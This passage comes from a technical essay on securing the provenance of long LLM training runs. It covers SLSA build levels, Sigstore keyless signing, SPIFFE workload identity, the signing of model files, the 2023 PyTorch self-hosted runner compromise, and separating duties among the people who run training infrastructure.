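| Settings | The launch command and configuration file for each of the 101 launches | Values that the script changes in memory |
| Data | The storage objects that the job may read, their digests, and which of them it opens | Which examples reached the model, and in what order |
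| Checkpoints | The checkpoint supplied to each restart, and the digest of each one saved | Whether the weights came from the training that the script describes |
| Progress | Which nodes ran, and when each launch began and ended | The number of training steps completed and the model's error at each |

In the example run, staff changed the learning rate by restarting the job with a new configuration file, so the scheduler could record both the old and new values. If they had instead sent the new rate to the running script over the network, the scheduler would have recorded one uninterrupted launch with the old value.

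The scheduler can show which data was available to the run but not which data the model learned from. A script could open every file in the approved dataset, discard the contents and train on text hidden in its own container image. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly uses provenance to establish which datasets were eligible, while its cryptographic proofs of the training itself are meant to establish which batches and updates the run used.

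L3 lets the control plane "verify" a field instead of generating it, so the script can supply the value. For example, the script can report a checkpoint's digest, and the storage system can recompute it to check that they match. Hashing a checkpoint the size of Beam's would take a little over two hours at one gigabyte per second, or less if the storage system processed the files in parallel. The platform could skip this check for the final weights, because SLSA lets tenants supply the digests of their outputs.

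### Experiment trackers as evidence

Training teams often have another record of many of the missing facts in an experiment tracker, a service such as MLflow or Weights & Biases that collects the settings and measurements a training script sends during a run. The tracker usually runs on a separate server, sometimes under another company's control, so its log can look independently produced.

But the tracker gets these values from the script, which is one of the tenant's steps. If an insider edits the script to train on the second data mixture but report the first, the tracker stores the false report. If the tracker also signs its log, the signature proves only that someone with the job's password sent that message at that time. The password is in the build environment, where any other process might use it. L3 requires the control plane to generate or verify every required field, and the control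 plane has done neither with these values.

The log is still useful evidence. If nobody can edit old entries, a dishonest employee has to lie during the run rather than after questions arise. Investigators can also compare the log with the scheduler's record. An hour of steady progress in the log is suspicious if the scheduler had no job running at the time.

A company could publish the log next to the provenance if it labeled the contents as the script's own claims. The tool kBs-aibom makes a similar distinction in inventories of AI systems, including training jobs, by marking each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved, according to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026). The labels would matter at a checkpoint like the "promotion gate" in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which checks a model's signatures and any provenance before allowing, quarantining or blocking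 the model. Such a gate should give the scheduler's observations more weight than the script's declarations, even if both have valid signatures.

### Long runs and thin records

None of these requirements limits how long a build may take. A signing service can sign the record of a 60-day job as quickly as that of a four-minute one. Separating the key matters more in the longer job, because malicious code in the example run would have 21,600 times as long to look for a way to reach the key. The control plane must also keep its observations until it signs. If it deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the records of about half the launches by the end of the run.

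Restarts are a bigger problem than the length of a run. According to Tekton's summary, Chains generates provenance once a run has completed successfully. A training platform that followed this rule would issue provenance for only one of the example run's 101 launches. The other 100 ended in a fault or a deliberate stop, but the weights they saved led to the released model. The rule suits software builds, where a failed attempt leaves nothing worth keeping. A training platform would have to sign a record for every launch and link each record to the checkpoint from which that launch started.

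The steps don't have to be scripted to meet the requirements either, because the control plane attests only to what it supplied and observed. If engineers make decisions inside the job, the signed record is still accurate, but it explains less of the result.

A scheduler's record of a training job can be useful even though the scheduler observes little of the job. It observes little more of an ordinary software build. The sample GitHub provenance in *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations* lists the repository, branch, commit, workflow file, triggering event, platform and run number, but nothing about what the compiler did. SLSA's maintainers acknowledge that provenance from a control plane is coarse in practice. Such a record is still enough to expose a build from the thief's repository. For the example run, a similar record could expose a launch from an unofficial container image, a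 dataset altered after the company froze it, or a restart from a checkpoint that no earlier launch had saved.

The skeptic is right that a training script can be less informative than the date library's code. An engineer can read the library's code at the recorded commit and work out what the build should have done, but can learn less from a training script if it takes instructions from elsewhere while it runs. The company can narrow this gap by putting the learning-rate schedule and the order of the data into files, and having the scheduler record the files' digests and pass the files to the job. The code and the record would then show what the run was supposed to do, though not that the accelerators did it.

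Trusted hardware might provide a closer view. *Atlas* (2025) is a framework for recording the provenance of machine learning pipelines. It runs its recording software in a trusted execution environment to protect it from tampering during the run, according to *Sentry* (2025). But *Atlas* leaves coordination between several training nodes to future work, and the example run has 1,000 nodes.

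## Short-lived certificates and workload identity in long jobs

Sigstore, which issues the certificates for GitHub's attestations, limits the damage from a copied signing key by having each signer create a new key for each signature and destroy it afterwards. It calls this "keyless" signing. Instead of a long-lived key, verifiers rely on the signer's identity, such as an email address or the name of a build workflow, and on evidence of when the signer made the signature.

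A Sigstore certificate lasts ten minutes, which is long enough for the date library's four-minute build. In the example run, a certificate issued at the start will have expired long before day 60.

### Keyless signing step by step

Suppose the date library's build job has just produced the file for version 2.4. The job gets a signed OpenID Connect identity token of the kind GitHub issues to its jobs. It then generates a key pair and signs the identity in the token with the private key to prove that it holds that key.

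The job sends the token, the public key and this proof to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. According to Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*, Fulcio confirms that the token came from the issuer it names, checks the proof, and issues a certificate tying the public key to the job's identity. It also adds the certificate to a public, append-only log, where the owner of an identity can look for certificates they did not request. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.

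The job now signs the file and destroys the private key. According to Sigstore's *Overview*, it then sends the file's digest, the signature and the public key to Rekor, a second public log, which records signatures and when they arrived.

When someone installs the library a year later, the certificate has expired, but the signature can still be verified. The verifier checks that the signature's timestamp falls within the ten minutes when the certificate was valid, and that the identity is the expected one. Expiry only prevents the job from signing anything else with that certificate.

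According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature shows that the signer authenticated with the certificate's identity at the time of signing, but not that they had any right to use it. If a thief takes over a volunteer's account, Fulcio will issue them a certificate, and the volunteer will find out only by watching the logs.

### The Rekor log and its clock

The scheme depends on the timestamp. In version 1 of Rekor, the timestamp comes from the log's own clock. Sigstore's *Timestamps* acknowledges that outsiders cannot verify this clock, and that the time is not part of the append-only data, so Rekor could change it without detection. Version 2 uses a separate timestamp authority, which signs the time together with the signature. Anyone can run such an authority, so a company can choose one outside its control.

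When Rekor version 2 became generally available, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* said that users would move to it automatically, but Sigstore has since dropped that plan. Sigstore says the public service will keep version 1 as its default "for the foreseeable future" because version 2 requires changes to signing software and the coming move to quantum-resistant cryptography will require further changes. Projects can still opt in to version 2, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes how a project called AICR has done so.

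An independent clock matters little for a single four-minute build but more for a 60-day run, where the order and spacing of many signatures can themselves be evidence.

### An identity for a running process

A person can prove their identity to Sigstore by logging in through a browser, but an unattended training job needs a workload identity. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. SPIRE has a central server and an agent on every node, and it checks the node before the process.

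When an agent starts, it must prove to the server which machine it is on. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* lists several kinds of proof. On a rented machine, the agent can present an identity document from the cloud provider, which the server checks with the provider. On a company's own hardware, it can use a private key held in a security chip. An administrator can also supply a single-use token, but that is inconvenient when the cluster has to replace a failed node automatically.

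The training process then requests a credential from the agent on its node. The agent uses the operating system to identify the process that made the request and looks up its properties, such as its user account, container or Kubernetes service account. SPIRE can also use job information from Slurm, a cluster scheduler, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. If the properties match an entry that an administrator has registered, the process gets the credential.

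This establishes that a process with the right properties is running on a recognized machine. It shows little about the code the process has loaded since starting. A malicious library inside the training process shares the process's user account, container and job number, so it can get the same credential. A platform aiming for L3 would therefore still sign provenance in the control plane, out of the job's reach.

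By default, SPIRE issues certificates for secure connections that last one hour and tokens that last five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential, as CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* explains. The agent replaces each certificate halfway through its life, so a job normally has at least 30 minutes left on its certificate if the server fails. The training software has to load the replacements, because a script that reads its certificate only at startup will be using an expired one an hour later.

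Operators who want more protection against outages can set an availability target of at least 24 hours. SPIRE then requires certificates that last at least 12 hours longer than the target. With a 24-hour target, a job could run for a day without the SPIRE server, but an attacker could use a stolen certificate for up to 36 hours instead of one hour.

### Who started the job, who runs it and who signs

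There is little reason to ask these questions separately about the date library's build. The volunteer pushes a tag, the platform starts a job, and the same job signs the file a few minutes later, before anything recorded in the job's token has had time to change.

In the example run, an engineer starts the job, the scheduler automatically restarts it after each fault, and staff order the two deliberate restarts. The scheduler's records show who or what triggered each launch. SPIRE's credentials identify the processes running at any moment. The signature on the released weights might come from the job, the platform's signing service or a release manager who had no part in the training.

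If the company also replaces 40 broken nodes during the run, the agent on each new node proves its identity from scratch. The training process there can receive the same SPIFFE identity as its predecessor, because an administrator can register one identity for a whole group of nodes. The job can therefore continue under one name, but the company can't tell from that name which machines took part. To find out, it would have to keep SPIRE's node records and leave off an optional setting that deletes the records of nodes with expired credentials.

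The keys that sign the credentials also change. Each SPIRE signing key lasts 24 hours by default, so the server needs at least 60 during the run. Processes connecting to each other need only the current keys, but an auditor checking a SPIFFE certificate from day 3 on day 60 needs a signing key that expired eight weeks earlier, or a longer-lived company authority that certified that key.

The log's address can also change, because Sigstore plans to replace the public instance of Rekor v2 periodically and freeze the old instance soon afterwards. A training script that hardcodes the address could work on day 1 and fail to sign on day 60. Sigstore warns against hardcoding the address in any pipeline that is hard to update, and a job on 8,000 accelerators is hard to update.

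Suppose the engineer who launched the run resigns on day 30. If the job signs with the engineer's personal account, disabling the account stops the job from getting new tokens. If the company keeps the account open to protect the run, the released model will carry the signature of someone who left a month earlier. A workload identity avoids both problems, provided the launch record still names the engineer.

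Permissions can also end before the job does. On day 40, the company's security staff might revoke this job's permission to sign models by deleting its entry from SPIRE. Agents check for changes every five seconds by default, but certificates already issued can remain valid for up to an hour. The accelerators also keep running after the entry is deleted. Sigstore lets each verifier decide how revocation affects signatures made before day 40. With reliable timestamps, a verifier can accept those signatures and reject later ones.

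### Sixty days of ten-minute certificates

The table gives the number of credentials that the example run would need if it signed every hourly checkpoint using the default lifetimes.

| Credential | Default lifetime | Number in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore certificate | 10 minutes | 1,440, one per checkpoint |
| SPIFFE token, used to request a Sigstore certificate | 5 minutes | 1,440, one per checkpoint |
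| SPIFFE certificate for a training process | 1 hour, with renewal after 30 minutes | 2,880 per process, or 2.88 million for one process on each of 1,000 nodes |
| SPIRE server's signing key | 24 hours | At least 60 |

The job needs a certificate only while it signs, so it is not in itself a problem that a ten-minute certificate covers only one of the run's 8,640 ten-minute intervals. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes this use, in which a training workflow gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The renewals are also manageable, since even 2.88 million of them average about one every two seconds, well below SPIRE's default limit of 500 signing requests per second from each network address.

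Automated systems can authenticate to Sigstore with SPIFFE credentials, according to Sigstore's *Security model*. But a Fulcio server has to trust the issuer of those credentials, so a company with a private cluster might have to run its own Fulcio server.

The company could sign once, on day 60. This takes one token and one certificate, and lets anyone detect a later change to the weights, but it provides no evidence about the previous 59 days. If an intruder with access to the storage system alters checkpoint 480 just before a restart on day 20, the job resumes from the altered weights and trains for 40 more days, and the final signature is still valid.

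If the job had signed checkpoint 480 when saving it, the scheduler could have checked the signature before the restart and found that the file no longer matched. This works only if the scheduler checks at all 100 restarts. Even then, if each checkpoint is signed separately, the intruder could replace checkpoint 480 with checkpoint 300, and the signature would still verify because the same job signed both.

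To prevent this, each signed statement can include the run's name, the checkpoint's number and the digest of the checkpoint from which training continued. The scheduler would then reject checkpoint 300 because it has the wrong number. An auditor could later follow the links back from the released weights through all 1,440 statements, and nobody could replace or remove a checkpoint in the middle without breaking a link. The statements are small, so the company could keep them even if it deleted most of the 11 petabytes of checkpoints. The auditor could then check the links but not the deleted files.

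*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends linking signatures between models, much as hourly checkpoints can be linked within one run. Its second maturity level, "signature chaining", links a model's signature to those of its dependencies, such as the base model it was fine-tuned from.

A complete chain still doesn't prove that any training took place. An insider who controls the signing identity could create, link and sign 1,440 files in an afternoon. Timestamps from an outside authority would expose this, because the signatures would be seconds apart instead of an hour apart. But a patient insider could get around this check by signing one file of random numbers every hour for 60 days. The chain also can't reveal harmful code inside the training process, since the job would sign the resulting checkpoints as usual. It also doesn't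 show whether the company trained two different models from checkpoint 700 and disclosed only one.

Frequent signing also has practical drawbacks. According to Sigstore, the public Rekor service aims for 99.5% availability, which allows about seven hours of downtime in 60 days, so about seven of the 1,440 signatures might be delayed. The job should keep training while it retries the signing, because otherwise a brief fault in a log could leave 8,000 accelerators idle.

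Public entries every hour would also let competitors see when the run started and when it stalled. A private log avoids this, but outsiders then have to trust the company not to rewrite it. Using an outside timestamp authority would reduce that problem without making the whole series public. Regular signing also helps anyone monitoring either kind of log, because the company expects one signature an hour and an extra one would stand out.

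### Signing a model that has many files

A released model usually consists of many files, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into the units that the model reads). If the producer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine files from two releases and every signature would still verify. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS instead puts one signature on a list of all the files and their digests. The signature is in a separate file, so it works with any model format. Producers can sign with Sigstore, a company's own certificates or an ordinary key pair.

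To verify a model, the user's software checks the signature on the list, computes the digests of the downloaded files and compares them with those in the list. For very large files, the list can contain a digest for each portion, so that several processors can compute the digests in parallel. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests also computing a single digest for the whole list. SLSA provenance could then refer to the model as one artifact.

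Signing takes almost no time once the files are hashed, but hashing can be slow. In a benchmark Sigstore published in 2024, a machine with 48 virtual processors signed a 14-gigabyte model in 12.2 seconds. This was a single run using one of two hashing methods. Another version of Sigstore's project notes gives 2.1 seconds for a model of that size. If signing time grew in proportion to size, a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint like Beam's would take about 1 hour 52 minutes at the slower rate and 19 minutes at the faster one.

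At the slower rate, a single machine could not keep up with hourly checkpoints. At either rate, hashing would outlast a ten-minute certificate, so the job should finish hashing before it requests one. A thousand nodes that each hashed a share could finish in about seven seconds, even at the slower rate. The signing library did not yet support distributed hashing in April 2025, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) mentions it only as a possible addition.

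That February, *change default shard size to 1GB* (spencerschrock, 2025) had already raised the library's default shard size from about one megabyte to one gigabyte. This made hashing 5% to 87% faster, depending on the model, and the list of digests about a thousand times shorter. A checkpoint the size of Beam's would need about 7,700 digests instead of several million.

Version 1.0 of the library came out in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). NVIDIA had started signing models a month earlier and has since signed all of its own models that it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. Google developed a prototype that automatically signs models when they are uploaded to Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets (OpenSSF, *Case Study*, 2025).

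Other adopters are more tentative. In 2026, IBM was signing its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* still called the feature experimental. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a "Technology Preview". Users may also have to check signatures themselves. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums on downloaded files automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure that requires another tool.

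The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also sees value in a second signature at publication. If Kaggle signs a file on upload, users can verify that it has not changed since Kaggle received it, but not that it is the file the training job produced.

A valid signature on a model shows who approved the files, but not which data or code produced them. IBM, for example, tells users to check for the identity "granite.preview@ibm.com". A match shows only that someone with access to that account signed the files. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore distinguishes an integrity claim, which ties a model's digest to a signer, from a provenance claim, which also describes the process and its inputs. The coalition overstates the benefit of signing when it writes that it makes producers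 "immune to claims of negligence", since the same signature could prove that a company released a faulty model.

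## Hosted platforms, self-hosted runners and separation inside one organization

A platform's signature is only as trustworthy as the machines and people behind it. SLSA's "hosted" requirement restricts the machines from Build L2 onward. Every build step must run "on shared or dedicated infrastructure, not on an individual's workstation".

If the date library's volunteer builds version 2.4 on a laptop, the release can reach L1 at most, because the volunteer or any malware on the laptop can change any file during the build. Moving builds to a few known platforms also makes auditing practical, since security staff can't realistically audit every contributor's laptop.

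### Hosted does not mean run by someone else

SLSA's definition of "hosted" allows dedicated infrastructure, and SLSA accepts build platforms that serve a single project. The example run's cluster can therefore count as hosted even if the company owns all 1,000 nodes. People often take "hosted" to mean "run by a third party", possibly because SLSA's examples (GitHub Actions, Google Cloud Build and Travis CI) all serve outside customers.

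Renting a machine is not enough either. Suppose a researcher rents a server with eight accelerators, logs in and starts a fine-tuning script by hand. A cloud company owns the server, but the researcher is using it as a workstation and can change anything on it, and no control plane writes the provenance. SLSA has no explicit rule for this case, but the server has the same weaknesses as the laptop.

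A third-party host can also have serious flaws. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) describes a misconfiguration that gave Khan access to GitHub's internal infrastructure. Many of GitHub's customers had made the same mistake. An attacker could very probably have used that access to put malicious code into the images from which GitHub creates its customers' build machines. GitHub paid Khan $20,000 for the report.

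The hosted requirement has no time limit, so a 60-day training run can meet it. But it applies to every build step, which makes it harder to meet in training, where the steps may be spread over several systems. If an engineer copies the last checkpoint to a workstation, converts it to the release format and uploads the result, the converted file has a new digest and was built on a workstation. The released model can then reach only L1, even if the training itself met L3. The company could avoid this by running the conversion as another job on the cluster.

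### Self-hosted runners

In GitHub Actions, a runner is a machine that runs a job's steps. GitHub supplies runners, but customers can also connect their own machines, which GitHub calls self-hosted runners. GitHub still assigns the jobs, but the customer has to secure the machine. A company that trains models may already own accelerators, which gives it a reason to use self-hosted runners. Despite the name, a self-hosted runner can count as "hosted" in SLSA's sense if it is in a data center, but not if it is on a developer's laptop.

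SLSA decides which machines must meet its requirements by asking which of them contribute to the provenance.

| Who contributes to the provenance | What must meet the requirements |
|---|---|
| Only the platform, which calls the runner for individual tasks | The platform |
| Only the runner | The runner |
| Both, or the platform gives the runner credentials for generating provenance | Both |

GitHub's usual attestations belong in the last row, because the job signs them on the runner using a token that GitHub issues. If the runner is self-hosted, a verifier has to trust the company's machine as well as GitHub.

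The first row is more troubling for training, because a runner that has no part in the provenance can still change the result. Suppose the company's official build is a short script on a small hosted machine. The script sends the training to the company's cluster, waits 60 days and collects the weights. SLSA explicitly allows an L3 build to call a self-hosted runner outside the platform's trust boundary, since the build itself requested the runner's influence. The platform could issue accurate L3 provenance for the script even though nobody had assessed the cluster that did all the training. An intruder on the cluster could swap the weights, and the provenance would still match a verifier's expectations.

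A verifier could discover this arrangement by reading the script, but the level would mean little unless the company included the cluster in the platform it asks others to trust. SLSA's maintainers say they may add requirements for self-hosted runners if they define levels above L3.

### One name for everything a verifier must trust

The builder.id field in SLSA's provenance format holds a URI that identifies the build platform as a whole. SLSA intends this URI alone to determine the build level. The URI should lead to a document that explains what it covers, which level the platform claims and which fields tenants can write.

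How much one build platform name should cover is a judgment call. A company's installation of Tekton can be a build platform, but the Tekton software alone is not, because a verifier also has to trust the people who run it. All the runners that GitHub operates might share one name, while each self-hosted runner might need its own, because a consumer may trust one company's machines and not another's.

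If a platform has modes with different security, each mode must have a different builder.id. Suppose the company's cluster has a production mode and a debug mode that lets researchers open a command line on any node. If both modes used the same builder.id, a verifier that granted it L3 would accept weights from a debug session as L3. With separate builder.ids, the verifier can grant L3 to production mode and leave debug mode off its list, and SLSA's procedure then treats debug mode as L1.

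SLSA also recommends a separate signing identity for each mode. Verifiers should accept only specific pairs of signer and platform, so someone who stole the debug mode's key could not use it to sign as production.

The platform may change during a long run. If the company moved the example run to a rented cluster on day 30, a verifier would also have to trust the cloud provider's staff. A provenance record has only one builder.id. The company could define one that covers both clusters, but a verifier would then have to rate it by the weaker cluster. A separate record for each of the 101 launches would be more precise, since each record could name the cluster that ran that launch.

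### The PyTorch compromise of 2023

PyTorch is an open-source library that many companies use to train models. In 2023, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan showed that an outsider could take over some of PyTorch's self-hosted runners. They published their account on 11 January 2024, according to Wiz's *PyTorch GitHub misconfiguration* (2024), and the flaw has since been fixed.

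Anyone can propose a change to a public repository, and projects often test such proposals automatically. PyTorch's settings required approval for newcomers but let anyone with an accepted contribution run code on the project's own machines without approval. The researchers qualified by fixing a typo. These machines also kept their state between jobs, so the researchers could remain on one and collect credentials from later jobs.

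With those credentials, they could alter PyTorch's published releases, upload files to its cloud storage and access more than 90 of the organization's repositories. They could probably also have added code to the main branch, but they did not try. SecurityWeek paraphrased Stawinski as saying the attack could have led to a "massive supply chain compromise".

The researchers reported the flaw in August 2023 to Meta, which handled PyTorch's security reports. Meta said in October that it considered the problem mitigated. The researchers disagreed, and discussions continued until December, when Meta explained its further fixes and paid a reward of $5,000 plus 10% for the delay. PyTorch chose not to require approval for every outside contributor and added other controls against abuse instead. Stawinski said the pair had not studied the new setup closely enough to judge it.

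Provenance checks could have caught a file that the researchers uploaded directly, but not a release built from malicious code in the official branch.

Security guidance is now stricter than PyTorch's old settings. Y-Security's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* advises projects never to use self-hosted runners with public repositories. For projects that do so anyway, it recommends requiring approval for every run by an external contributor and destroying the runner's environment afterwards. The energy company Equinor bans the same practice in its *GitHub Actions and Self-Hosted Runners*, and also has teams write a threat model that the owners of the risk must accept. The runner manager described in Charmhub's *github-runner docs* automates some of these protections. It gives each runner its own single-use virtual machine and enforces repository settings meant to ensure that someone trusted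 has reviewed the code.

Other advice is meant to limit what an intruder can gain. GitHub's *Compromised runners* tells users never to put a personal account's SSH keys in a workflow, because those keys open every repository the person can reach. A stolen deploy key does less damage because it opens only one repository. *Secure use* warns that jobs within one workflow can compromise each other, for example by writing to a directory that a later job reads.

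In a March 2026 roadmap, GitHub (2026) promised more secure defaults, credentials with narrower permissions and enforceable network limits for runners. By mid-2026, it was previewing an allow list that lets administrators control who can trigger workflows. The allow list addresses the weakness in PyTorch's setup more directly than the minimum software version for newly registered self-hosted runners, which GitHub (2026) had scheduled for 16 March 2026.

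### When one company fills every role

The company in the example run keeps its code private, so outsiders cannot propose changes to it. The main problem is that its own staff both use the platform as tenants and run it.

SLSA describes three attackers against whom consumers should assess a platform. Each can do everything the previous one can.

| Attacker | Added powers | Equivalent in the example run | Main protection |
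|---|---|---|---|
| Project contributor | Start builds of their own and run any code in them; read and copy the target's source | A researcher in another team with an account on the cluster | L3 isolation, and expectations about the source and parameters |
| Project maintainer | Change the target's source and configuration; start builds under its name | A member of the training team | Source review; at L3, the maintainer cannot forge the provenance |
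| Platform administrator | Run code on the platform itself; read its network traffic and signing keys; log in to build environments | An engineer with full control of the scheduler and nodes | None from the Build levels |

The table assumes that maintainers and administrators are different people. In a small company, one team may write the training code and also run the cluster. Anyone on that team could then alter checkpoint 900, edit the scheduler's logs to match and have the signing service sign the result, leaving provenance that looks exactly like that of an untampered run.

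SLSA's verification advice doesn't cover a team that runs both the platform and the training code. It assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish packages but cannot write to the source repository and has no inside access to trusted systems. The combined team has both kinds of access. Even L2 is hard for its platform to meet, because L2 requires a control plane outside the tenant's control. Documenting the scheduler and the training code as separate components doesn't help if the same people can edit both.

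Separation therefore has to be between people's permissions, which is possible within one company. The training team could be allowed to submit jobs but not to change the scheduler, the signing service or stored checkpoints, while infrastructure engineers could be allowed to maintain those systems but not to approve changes to the training code. SLSA recommends that many teams share one build platform to spread the cost of securing it, and in a larger company this also tends to put the platform under separate management.

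Long runs make the separation harder to maintain. An administrator rarely needs to log in to the date library's virtual machine, which exists for four minutes. In the example run, 98 faults occur over 60 days, and on-call engineers may have to log in to the affected nodes during the build. SLSA's example of administrator abuse is an on-call engineer who uses such access to modify a running build. Temporary permissions also tend to accumulate, and a two-month run allows more time for this. SLSA's maintainers write that "humans almost always end up getting in the access control lists".

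### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google built a working version of this separation for its own software. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks what may run on Borg, the system that runs jobs on Google's clusters. SLSA grew out of BAB. Google (2019) credited BAB with reducing insider risk when it announced a white paper on the system. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that team members know and trust one another, but as a company grows, so does the chance that one of them will tamper with something or that an attacker will take over someone's workstation.

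Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a process in which an engineer's change normally needs approval from at least one other engineer. A build system separate from the employees who use it then builds the code and signs a record of the sources, dependencies and parameters.

Each service also has a policy on which code and configuration may run under its identity. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks with BAB whether the job meets the policy. If it does not, the controller will not start the job or issue its credentials, even if the person who submitted it has permission to deploy.

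If an engineer builds a doctored program on a workstation and tries to run it as a protected service, the controller refuses to start it because it has no record from the approved build system. Loosening the policy first would also be a code change, which needs a second person's approval. An engineer acting alone can only use the emergency override, which exists because an outage may require code that nobody has had time to review. The engineer must give a reason for using it. BAB then logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of its code and alerts both Google's central security team and the team that owns the service, which makes abuse hard to hide but doesn't prevent it.

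A similar check would suit the restarts in the example run. The 98 restarts after faults use code and settings that someone has already reviewed, so the scheduler could approve them automatically. A second engineer would have to approve the new learning rate and the new data mixture in the two deliberate restarts. If training became unstable overnight, the on-call engineer could use the override and leave a written reason.

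BAB also checks running jobs against their current policies at least once a day, which matters more for a two-month training job than for a short one. If the company tightened its policy on day 20, the next daily check would find that the job no longer complied. Google's system then notifies the job's owners, who have to decide what to do.

BAB is weaker evidence for training than for ordinary services. Google says human review before deployment does not suit the "iterative development of machine learning code". It says it uses alternative controls there but does not describe them. Services without access to sensitive data can also have looser policies. A company might reasonably exempt small experiments and require full review for a release run. But if the release run started from an experiment's checkpoint, the unreviewed work would become part of the released model.

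Chaudhuri and colleagues call higher Build levels "particularly challenging" for models because training is long, uses a lot of resources and is hard to sandbox. In 2024, Google was adopting signed provenance that ties each of its models to the service account that trained it. It was also exploring whether it could extract provenance from its existing data access logs, instead of relying only on its AI platforms for a full list of inputs. If the training team could not edit those logs, the logs would provide a second record of the run, kept by people with different permissions. However, Chaudhuri and colleagues say that low-level logs are often hard to match to particular models and datasets.

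### Administrators and the assessment of platforms

No Build level protects against a malicious administrator, so under SLSA, consumers should reject a platform's provenance unless they trust its controls against such abuse. A platform can therefore meet L3 whether it has three administrators who need each other's approval or 200 who don't.

SLSA provides questions that consumers can ask when assessing a platform, such as how an employee could use privileged access to influence a build, roughly how many employees have that access, and whether the platform requires two-person approval or keeps audit logs. They can also ask how often the platform replaces its keys and whether it has tested its plan for recovering from a stolen key. Consumers should also ask how long a compromised build environment could remain active, which is about four minutes for the date library but could be weeks on a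 training cluster.

The platform's operator can publish its own answers or hire an outside auditor. Under SLSA, evidence for a self-assessment should be public, but evidence given to an auditor need not be. SLSA recommends repeating assessments regularly. In its example, a small software team tests its defenses once a year and certifies itself. An annual assessment could easily miss an entire 60-day run, including any emergency access the company granted during it.

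SLSA's maintainers have suggested a future Platform Operations track, which might bring back requirements from version 0.1, such as approval, logging and auditing of all physical and remote access to the platform. Consumers now have only a questionnaire, and such a track would give them a level to check.

### What provenance is worth when a company issues it about itself

A skeptic could argue that outsiders gain very little from the example run's provenance, because the company wrote the code, ran the cluster, holds the signing key and decides what to publish. If its leadership wanted to hide a dataset, the company could sign a record that left it out, and outsiders who checked the signature would learn only that the company vouches for the record.

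This is true if the company is dishonest, and nothing in SLSA contradicts it. But many customers already trust a company's leadership to some extent, or they wouldn't use its model. They have less reason to trust every employee and contractor with access to the weights. Provenance that the company checks before release can stop one of those people from substituting a different model, and customers benefit even if they never see the provenance. SLSA's maintainers consider use within one organization the simplest case, because nobody has to transfer trust to another organization.

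Separate administration gives an outsider somewhat more reason to trust the company's records. If the training team cannot alter the scheduler's records, falsifying them requires cooperation between teams, and more people could later reveal it. The outsider still has to trust the company's claim that the teams are separate. The outsider can check even less if the company publishes a Verification Summary Attestation instead of the full provenance, as SLSA suggests for companies that want to keep details private.

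The software company Chainguard hired an outside assessor, Coalfire, to examine the system that builds its container images. According to Chainguard's *Proven, not promised*, Coalfire reviewed the system's isolation, change management, provenance generation and protection of signing keys, and found that it met Build L3. Chainguard argues that customers should not have to accept a vendor's assessment of itself, but acknowledges that SLSA has no universal certification program. Without one, customers have to judge the assessor as well as the vendor.

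Chainguard's result is good evidence that an outsider can assess a platform for ordinary software builds. An assessor of the example run's cluster would have to examine much more, including who could access the 1,000 nodes and the stored checkpoints over two months. After day 60, the assessor could at least check the access logs to see whether the separation had lasted for the whole run. Hardware that measures and reports the software on each node could reduce how much the assessor has to trust the operator.

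## Isolated and ephemeral build environments

Build L3 requires the platform to prevent builds from interfering with one another, even builds of the same project. An assessor must check this even if they are satisfied with the people running the platform. SLSA divides the requirement into five guarantees.

No build may have access to the platform's secrets, such as the signing key that the thief copied in the earlier example.

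SLSA requires that builds running at the same time cannot influence one another. In its example, a platform runs all of a project's builds on one machine under the same Linux user account. An attacker starts a malicious build that waits for another build, then starts a benign one. Because both use the same account, the malicious build can replace the benign build's source files with its own. The provenance still names the official source, even though the build used the attacker's files, and the attacker never had to touch the repository or the signing key. Running each build in a separate virtual machine would prevent this.

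A build also must not leave behind anything that affects a later one. In SLSA's example, a platform reuses the same machine between builds. An attacker's build replaces make, a common program that runs a project's build commands, with a malicious version. The next build on that machine is harmless in itself, but it runs the attacker's make. Starting every build from a clean machine image prevents this.

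The remaining guarantees concern caches and services that allow remote influence. One build must not be able to plant false cache entries for another. The platform may open a service such as SSH only if the provenance lists every interaction with it as an external parameter.

### One fresh environment for each build

SLSA's rule against leaving things behind also requires an ephemeral environment for each build. Version 0.1 listed this requirement separately, and its *Requirements* page called for an environment "provisioned solely for this build, and not reused from a prior build".

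Neither version limits how long an ephemeral environment can last. A virtual machine that exists for four minutes is ephemeral if the platform created it for one build, and so is a cluster created for a single build that takes 60 days. A machine that runs two three-minute builds in a row is not ephemeral unless the platform wipes it between them.

In Google Cloud Build, files can persist within a build, however long it takes, but not from one build to the next. According to Google Cloud's *Build configuration file schema*, the steps of a build share a workspace, so a later step can read a file that an earlier one wrote. The service discards the build's storage volumes when the build ends.

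Build services set their own time limits. The table compares the limits in GitHub's and Google Cloud's documentation with the example run's 60 days.

| Service | Maximum | Consecutive pieces needed for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions, job on GitHub's own runners | 6 hours | 240 |
| Google Cloud Build, whole build | 24 hours (60 minutes unless the tenant changes it) | 60 |
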